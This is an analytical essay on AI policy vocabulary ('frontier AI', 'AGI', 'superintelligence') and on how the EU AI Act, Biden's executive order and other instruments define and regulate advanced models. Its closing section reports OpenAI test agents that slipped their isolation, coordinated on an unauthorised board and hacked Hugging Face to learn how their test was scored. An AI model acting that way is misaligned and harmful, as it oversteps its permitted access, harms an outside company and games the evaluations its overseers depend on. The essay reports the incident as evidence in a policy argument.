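In spring 2023, the leading AI companies spoke publicly about AGI, superintelligence and extinction. By autumn, the British government and the companies' industry body were talking about "frontier AI". One interpretation is that people worried about AGI or superintelligence adopted a more sober term so that officials would listen.

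This claim holds only if the people who promoted the term worried about AGI and superintelligence, avoided those words in texts for policymakers, did so because they expected officials to react badly to them, and used the new term to express the same worry. Documents from 2023 support the first and last of these four premises fairly well. The second is only partly true, and the evidence for the third is indirect.

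### From "AGI labs" to "frontier AI developers"

The best evidence for the claim comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In April and May 2023, seven of its researchers asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risks, and 51 replied. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), defined AGI as systems that reach or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, a definition the researchers admitted was vague. "AGI labs" meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which said they were trying to build AGI, and Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research.

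Two of the seven, Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, also co-wrote July's *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gives much of the same advice. In the survey, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI labs should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside auditors. The July paper proposed similar standards for frontier AI and cited the survey in support. It doesn't discuss superintelligence or extinction, and "AGI labs" appears only in three footnotes about the survey.

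One proposal appears in discussions of AGI, superintelligence and frontier AI. The survey included the statement "avoid capabilities jumps". It drew more disagreement than any other statement, but only 16 per cent of respondents disagreed. OpenAI's post of 22 May on governing superintelligence suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year "at the frontier". In July, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that frontier developers avoid large jumps, which a standard could define by comparing a new model's training compute with that of the largest model known to be safe. The three founders who signed OpenAI's post thanked their colleagues Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who both co-wrote the July paper.

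Concern about losing control of AI also remained after the vocabulary changed. Anderljung and colleagues list "evading human control" among the dangerous capabilities, citing works such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In a footnote, they add that, according to some researchers, current training methods might produce deceptive systems by default. The main text refers to "severe risks to public safety", but a legislator who followed the references would soon reach the literature on existential risk.

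However, the July paper also covers dangers that don't require AGI. A model might help a novice make a chemical weapon while being much worse than people at most tasks. Some of the 24 authors may not have worried about AGI at all, since a note on the first page says that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

"Frontier AI" replaced an older name for the companies trying to build AGI, but it did not mean AGI or superintelligence. "AGI labs should allow outside audits" means almost the same thing with "frontier AI developers" in place of "AGI labs", because in 2023 both phrases referred to nearly the same companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of frontier AI companies, the same three that Schuett and colleagues had named as trying to build AGI. The terms are not interchangeable in sentences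 about the systems themselves. OpenAI's founders wrote that superintelligence would be more powerful than any technology humanity had dealt with before, a claim that would not have made sense about GPT-4.

### How far people avoided the older words

Schuett and colleagues put "AGI" in their title even though they hoped to inform regulation in the United States, the EU and Britain. They noted that some policymakers already used the term. OpenAI's founders wrote about existential risk and wanted their proposed international agency to focus on it, while individual countries decided matters such as what a chatbot may say. That summer the company announced "Superalignment", an effort to align superintelligence with human intentions. Although OpenAI also published the July paper, it was evidently not hiding its interest in superintelligence.

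Not every official was put off by the plainer words. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of May's extinction statement, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a critical account by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites research in which policymakers were more likely than AI researchers to define AI by comparing it with humans. Definitions of AGI make the same comparison, so the idea was familiar to officials, whatever they thought of the name.

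### The Forum post on six terms

The main evidence about motives is *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss extreme risks from AI. Its author, whom a commenter addresses as Oliver, wrote in a personal capacity. The post probably dates from August or early September 2023, since it mentions the Frontier Model Forum, founded in late July, but still uses the old name of Britain's AI taskforce.

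Oliver wrote especially for people trying to improve government policy. He wanted them to choose a term that fitted the systems they had in mind and had no "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience. The table summarises his view of the six main terms.

| Term | What it refers to | Expected reception |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The few most advanced models at a given time | Good in Washington, but might suggest sympathy with the industry |
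| Advanced AI | Unclear until the speaker defines it | Neutral and free of jargon |
| General-purpose AI | Systems that can do many tasks, including both GPT-4 and a future AGI | Less speculative than "AGI" and less closely linked to AI developers |
| AGI | Systems that can do many tasks, with a higher standard of ability | Off-putting to many as science fiction, and "marketing hype" to some |
| Transformative AI | AI with effects comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Jargon, though less likely to create hype |
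| Superintelligence | Systems much smarter than humans | Science fiction to many, and likely to divide people |

The post shows that at least some people worried about extreme risks chose their words with officials in mind. Oliver thought "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" were usually the worst of the six for non-specialists. But he was writing after the July paper, so his post cannot show why the paper used "frontier". He also recommended the word only for discussions of the most advanced models of the day, a restriction he would have had no reason to make if he had regarded "frontier AI" as a polite synonym for AGI.

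Another reason he mentioned for avoiding "AGI" was that talking about it could make it seem more achievable and so encourage more people to try to build it. In a footnote he conceded that this mattered less after ChatGPT's release, because AGI was already attracting so much attention.

Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the "AGI safety" survey, told Oliver that "AGI" had "some baggage", but that he disliked the term mainly because it sounded specific and he didn't know what it meant. He was also wary of suggesting that AI would turn from safe to catastrophic at one identifiable threshold. Another commenter quoted Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's post on superintelligence, as regretting the company's reliance on "AGI", since GPT-3 was already general without being as competent as a human.

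### A word that regulators could apply

Garfinkel's complaint suggests a rival explanation, that "frontier AI" suited regulation better because it referred to models that officials could examine. An inspector can ask how much compute a company plans to use, or test whether a finished model helps with a cyberattack. A rule about AGI would require the inspector to decide whether a system equalled humans across a wide range of tasks, with no agreement on which tasks or which humans to use.

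*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between definitions for building AI, for studying its effects and for regulating it. "AGI" fits best with the first kind because it named a goal for researchers and companies. Lawmakers need definitions for regulation, and a model already in training or on sale is easier to define in law than AGI. The British discussion paper could explain how frontier AI worked by describing how companies trained models such as GPT-4.

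This explanation also has a weakness, because Anderljung and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that nobody had yet built. They said they avoided "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's AI Act, but did not explain why they avoided "AGI".

Early drafts of the July paper, or notes from the workshop that discussed one, could help decide between the two explanations. If a draft proposed rules for "AGI developers" and a later version changed only the name, after someone remarked that the term would alarm Congress, that would be strong evidence for substitution. The other explanation would be more plausible if the authors changed the name while working out which training runs the rules should cover.

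If "frontier" had been only a euphemism, people should have had less use for it once they could speak openly of superintelligence. In his May 2026 memo, Sexton wrote that the leading companies increasingly described frontier development as a transition to superintelligence. Yet he still recommended that lawmakers regulate "frontier models" and define them by their capabilities. This favours the rival explanation, though habit may also have played a part, because California and New York had already passed laws on such models.

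A clearer case of substitution took place within the industry. According to The Verge's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*, companies began to play down "AGI" and invent their own terms for much the same abilities. "Frontier AI", by contrast, shifted the discussion from a distant goal to the models that companies were building at the time.

Some of the July authors may have valued "frontier AI" for both its tact and its precision, but the need for precision accounts for more of the evidence. It explains why people who wrote openly about AGI in May used a different term for proposed regulation in July, and why that term remained useful when "superintelligence" was no longer embarrassing.

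### What the change gained and lost

The new vocabulary made agreement easier. Somebody who thought AGI was centuries away could still support testing the next model for its ability to help with weapons. Contributors to the July paper included one person from Microsoft, two from a commercial law firm and one from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Britain could also set up a testing institute without first deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

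However, "frontier AI" does not convey how bad the worst outcome might be, which is a serious fault for people who want extinction risk named plainly. A "severe risk to public safety" could mean a chemical leak, whereas May's one-sentence statement put extinction alongside nuclear war. A legislature can spend years debating audits and incident reports for frontier models without voting on whether companies may try to build a system that could escape human control. Citizens who would have opposed that aim may never realise it is at issue.

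The term can also affect which rules governments choose. If the danger is a superintelligent system, testing a finished model may be too late, because the system could cause harm while its developers are still training it or using it internally. Anderljung and colleagues partly accepted this argument and suggested that governments might eventually require a licence to develop a frontier model as well as to release one. But a regulator who thinks of frontier AI as a series of commercial products has less reason to intervene so early.

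Other critics wanted less talk of extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that extreme positions on matters such as superintelligence weaken AI governance. They said they took the long-term risks of very powerful systems seriously, but opposed basing policy on abstractions. From their point of view, a term that refers to actual models is an improvement, as long as it doesn't bring back the same speculation under another name.

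### "Super intelligence" in official language

By September 2026 the older term "superintelligence" was in use again in Washington. On 22 September President Trump announced that the government would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, Axios). Axios also reported that the United States and China would hold talks under that name, although China's statement called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

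Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports and websites. It exempts statutes and does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations. Trump's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* adds that the definition must reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". The federal meaning of superintelligence may therefore come to depend on where that frontier lies.

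Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that the government's use of the term currently has little to do with what researchers mean by it. Under the order, agencies must apply the term to anything they used to call AI, which could include a spam filter.

The motive for this change is much better documented than the motive for adopting "frontier AI". Trump believes that AI has a branding problem, and the Hindustan Times reported that he wanted to improve public opinion at a time when 71 per cent of people in one poll favoured stricter guardrails. His administration openly chose a word for its effect on an audience, as the substitution claim supposes that worried researchers did in 2023, but its aim was to make people less worried. The word had become respectable in Washington, but Trump did not accept the concern behind it. Two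 weeks before the change, he had dismissed as a "hoax" the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

Other politicians use "superintelligence" in its older sense. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, quoted by WLRN, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those able to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Because of the word "match", the ban would include much of what others call AGI. Companies now mention the danger in formal documents too. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" as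 a risk factor in its stock-market flotation prospectus.

### Whether "frontier" is now the moderate word

"Frontier" sounds moderate next to the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar want on one kind of system. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require audits of AI developers rather than forbid them to pursue superintelligence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

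The moderate position can still involve strong powers. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek criminal penalties if the company refused to comply. This is more moderate than a ban, but it would be a major intervention in a country that has no general federal law on frontier models. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that even licensing might be an excessive burden for the models of the day.

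The two approaches may also be hard to separate in practice. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, officials would have to recognise a forbidden system before anyone finished building it. They would probably have to monitor the largest training runs and the most capable existing models, and the law would have to define both.

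## Rival legal terms: foundation, general-purpose and dual-use models

Neither the EU's AI Act nor President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "frontier AI" as its legal term. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and has stricter rules for those "with systemic risk", while the order applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats these phrases as attempts to deal with the same problem posed by the most advanced models, but notes that they are not synonyms.

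"Foundation model" describes how developers make a model, and "general-purpose" describes the range of tasks people can use it for. "Dual-use", a term from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses, describes how people could misuse a model. "Frontier" describes how a model ranks against others. On some readings, GPT-4 fitted all four descriptions in 2023, but most models fit only some of them.

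Legislators cannot safely leave such terms undefined. Courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, and this may differ from what experts meant. Companies that don't know whether a rule covers them may also spend money on needless compliance or break the rule by accident.

### The European dispute of late 2023

In autumn 2023 the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Spain, which then chaired the council of member states, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Spain needed the adjective because the term "foundation model" didn't specify a minimum level of ability.

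In November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be dropped, arguing that they would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. The European Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10 per cent at most (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

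Italy joined France and Germany in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments welcomed the Act as a whole but wanted it to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology, because they thought the risks lay in the applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Each developer would publish a "model card" describing its model's workings, capabilities and limits. A public body might check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first.

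The three governments made two separate arguments. The first was that all the risk lies in applications, which would make rules on models pointless everywhere. The second was about competitiveness. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe should regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". This argument could be right even if rules on models made people safer. The argument about risk is weaker, since someone can steal a model's weights even if nobody has built an application on them.

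The European Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for both tiers and imposes binding duties on both, so the three governments lost on the main point. However, it also lets companies use a code of practice to show compliance, which gave the governments part of what they had asked for.

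### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the Act, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk as *Article 3*, defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for building into many other products. Self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by filling in missing parts of the data, appears only as an example, so a model that gained the same range of abilities by another method would still be covered. The definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

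"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that set a threshold for training compute. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. A model of GPT-3's size, which takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the usual rule of thumb, would qualify. The Commission's draft had set the compute threshold ten times lower.

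The figure is only a guide. As Freshfields explained, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images does not qualify even if its training used more compute, while a sufficiently versatile model can qualify with less. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had by then identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. This lower tier therefore includes far more models than are usually called frontier.

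All developers in the lower tier have four main duties. They must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that a developer that releases its model under an open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but not from the duties on copyright and training data.

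A company that modifies somebody else's model does not usually take on these duties. It becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant, and the guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its discharge letters would use far less compute than that.

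### Models "with systemic risk"

A model can enter the stricter tier in two ways under Article 51 of the AI Act. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The British government defined frontier AI in almost the same way for the Bletchley summit. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

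The name of the tier is slightly misleading. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, or that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach. Under the first route, however, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model, because the Act assumes that a model that ranks high in capability poses such a risk. Nobody has to show that the model could help make a weapon or crash a power grid.

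The second route allows the tier to include models behind the frontier. The criteria for designation include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. A chatbot model somewhat behind the best could qualify because a large share of Europeans rely on it. The European Commission accordingly describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or from others with an equivalent impact.

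To save officials from ranking every model, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's preamble, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, officials should adjust this "initial" threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it without a new law from the Parliament, but the official text as amended in July 2026 still has 10^25.

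A company whose model will meet the test must notify without delay the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can then contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite the compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge. In practice, the developer has to demonstrate that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones, Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

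If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on poor data, and the model scores far below the leading models on standard tests, the company has a good case for keeping it out of the tier. There might also be a case for removing a model that once led the field but has since fallen behind, which would let old models leave the tier as the frontier moves. A promise to block dangerous answers would probably not help, because a filter does not change how capable the underlying model is.

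Developers in this tier have all the duties of the lower one. They must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Developers in this tier who release the weights under an open licence are not exempt.

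### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties, such as the duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, are broad, and companies may be unsure how to meet them. On 10 July 2025 independent experts delivered the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the Commission. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

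Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have the same obligations whether or not they sign. A developer of a model with systemic risk can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. This is a less predictable way to prove compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, as did Mistral, whose prospects France and Germany had cited in arguing against binding rules. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

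The Code also narrows what "systemic risk" means in practice. Maldonado lists its four main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act's definition is wide enough to include serious harm to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination. A company that concentrates on the four risks will spend most of its effort on the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

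### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations during the first year. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

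The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers that included some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the office.

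Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, adds that developers of models classified as having systemic risk received additional questions about their stricter duties. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, but if the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model.

The EU started in 2021 with rules on particular uses of AI. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

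### Dual-use foundation models in the United States

Biden's order combined the language of foundation models with a test of danger. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as one that

- developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision;
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- people can use in many different settings; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

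The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. Three of the four risks in the later European Code closely resemble these.

A model with safeguards still falls into the category, because somebody with access to the weights could remove them with further training. Paul Scharre explained in CNAS's commentary on the order (2023) that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying it may cost only a few hundred. This is why the order covers models that someone "could easily" make dangerous.

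The order's definition, like the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, combines general ability with possible danger, but its minimum model size is hard to defend. A company could distil a large model into one with 8 billion parameters that keeps much of the original's ability but falls outside the definition. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, smaller variants of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose.

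A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it had to report anything, because someone would first have to judge how well a model performed at dangerous tasks. The order therefore required the commerce secretary to set technical criteria. Until then, the reporting duties would apply to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

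The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model of proteins or genomes can be dangerous without being large. It also covered models outside the order's own definition. Developers would have had to report a model that only designs proteins, even though such a model would hardly be "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, how they secured those runs, who held the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days and one of 10^23 in about seventeen minutes.

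An executive order cannot create new powers, so Biden relied on two existing laws. To require reports from developers, he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over private industry for national defence. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies in declared emergencies, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. Neither part of the order required a licence to train a model or gave officials power to block its release.

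The order and the AI Act also use their thresholds differently. *Legal Considerations* points out that crossing 10^25 FLOP is enough to bring a model into the EU's stricter tier, but the Commission can also include models below that threshold. Among general-purpose models, the order's temporary test covered only those above 10^26 FLOP. The American rule was easier to apply, and a company could stay outside it by doing slightly less training.

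No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden signed the order. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump had already rescinded the order on 20 January. The main threshold therefore never applied to a released model, although the order would have required a developer to report a large enough training run before release.

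### The G7 and the International AI Safety Report

International bodies needed terms that did not commit their members to either legal system. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order, the G7 countries published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing "advanced AI systems". The G7 explained the phrase only as meaning the most advanced systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI.

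This wording let the United States, the United Kingdom and the other European members agree on one code while they were still settling their own definitions. The code's recommendations include much of what later became law in Europe, such as testing for risks and reporting on a system's limits. A company just behind the leaders cannot tell whether the code applies to it, but this uncertainty matters little because nothing happens to companies that ignore the code.

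The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for AI that can do a wide variety of tasks. The term covers a cheap model from last year as well as the newest one, so it suits a review of the evidence better than "frontier AI", whose members keep changing. It is easily confused with the EU's term, but the report's definition sets no compute threshold and creates no legal duties.

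### One model under each term

| Term | Test | Compute threshold | Duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Broad training data, adaptable to many tasks | None | None | Research term, also used inside legal definitions |
| General-purpose AI model (EU) | Performs a wide range of tasks | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | In force since August 2025 |
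| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Matches the most advanced models or has equivalent impact | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Dual-use foundation model (US) | Could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks | 10^26 for reporting; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the government | Order rescinded in January 2025 |
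| Frontier AI (UK, Bletchley summit) | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | None | None | No British law; American states have their own definitions |
| Advanced AI systems (G7) | Among the most advanced | None | Voluntary code | Still voluntary |
| General-purpose AI (International AI Safety Report) | Does a wide variety of tasks | None | None | Scientific term |

Consider a language model with 400 billion parameters that a company trains on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training compute is about

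6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

On most tests, the model scores slightly below the best models on the market. It is good at finding flaws in software, and its safeguards are easy to remove.

The model is a foundation model and, in the International AI Safety Report's sense, general-purpose AI, but neither label creates any obligation for the company. It isn't frontier AI by the British summit definition, because it doesn't match the leading models. The G7 code might apply, depending on how many systems count as "the most advanced".

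In the EU, the model clearly counts as a general-purpose AI model. The law also presumes that it poses systemic risk, because its compute is more than three times the threshold. The company must notify the AI Office and meet the stricter duties unless it can show that its model is far enough behind the leading ones, and the Commission may not accept a slight gap as enough.

The model would probably have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order because of its skill with software flaws. But its training used only about a third of the compute needed to trigger the reporting duty under the order's temporary test, so the company would not have had to report its test results.

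The positions are reversed for a protein-design model trained on biological sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would have had to report to the US government, but the model would probably fall outside both EU tiers because it does only one kind of task and doesn't generate language, images or video.

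## The argument for regulating the most capable models as a separate class

Both the EU's AI Act and Biden's order placed extra duties on the most capable models. The most detailed early argument for doing so came from Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023. It has five premises, the first three of which describe what they called the "unexpected capabilities", "deployment safety" and "proliferation" problems:

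1. Dangerous abilities can appear in a general-purpose model without its developer predicting or noticing them.
2. Once a model is widely available, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it.
3. The abilities of the best models soon spread to other people, including criminals and hostile governments.
4. Training such a model takes so much money and computing power that few developers can do it, which makes them easy to find and regulate.
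5. Laws on particular uses of AI, such as policing or running power grids, miss some of the most serious risks.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new model, and users discover six months later that it can give real help in making a pathogen. The company didn't know about this ability at release and cannot recall the copies. A law on AI in hospitals or recruitment does not address misuse by a terrorist who has downloaded a copy. If cases like this are possible, some duties have to apply before release.

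The argument assumes that the possible harm, even if unlikely, would be so severe that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate.

### Standards, information and licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first was a process for writing safety standards, involving AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested an initial set of standards, under which developers would assess a model's dangerous abilities and how reliably they could control it, let outside experts examine it, decide on release according to the risk, and keep watching for new information afterwards.

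They gave examples of how release decisions might work. A chatbot that can answer primary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that can read scientific papers as well as a person, but cannot generate new ideas, might be released under close monitoring for a year. If a model could help develop vaccines but also help predict dangerous changes in a virus, the developer might check customers' identities and block some uses. The developer should not release a model that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it.

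The second building block was to give regulators information through compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. The third was to make companies comply, which could begin with voluntary certification and progress to an authority that could publish violations and impose fines. The strictest option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one.

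A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new medicine. Licences for development are rarer, but American law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The argument for licensing development was that thieves might steal a model before its release, or a company might use it internally on a large scale without selling it. Even so, *Frontier AI Regulation* supported licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches seemed inadequate.

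### Whether abilities appear without warning

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular skills can improve much more abruptly. Researchers had seen sudden gains in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and Anderljung and colleagues based their first premise on such results.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, had already challenged this interpretation. It argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If the model has the same chance *p* of getting each digit right, and its errors are independent, its chance of passing is *p*^10.

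| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers who count correct digits see steady progress, while those who count only perfect answers see a model go from almost complete failure to frequent success after a modest improvement.

Anderljung and colleagues replied in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. A self-driving car, for example, either crashes or doesn't. They also pointed out that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict success. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether the better wrong answer is the one that is numerically closer or the one with only one mistaken operation.

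The first premise could hold even if the critics are right about what causes the jumps. A cyberattack can also require many steps to go right, in which case the same arithmetic applies. If a model's success rate on each of ten steps rose from 70 to 90 per cent, it would go from nearly always failing to succeeding about a third of the time. But if the critics are right, regulators might be able to predict such a jump by testing the steps separately. The July paper itself called for experiments on small versions of a model to predict what the full one could do.

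The evidence for surprises after release is harder to dispute. Users improved the performance of existing models by asking them to reason step by step, and developers have extended models' abilities by connecting them to calculators and search engines. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Testing at release cannot cover techniques invented later.

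### Evidence on hacking and biology

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

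The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The incident is good evidence for the first premise's claim that developers can miss dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence for its claim that new skills appear suddenly. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, so it can hardly have been surprised that the agents had some. It was surprising that large numbers of them used it on a real company, and that OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them. The incident also strengthens the case for rules that apply before release, because the harm occurred during the company's own testing.

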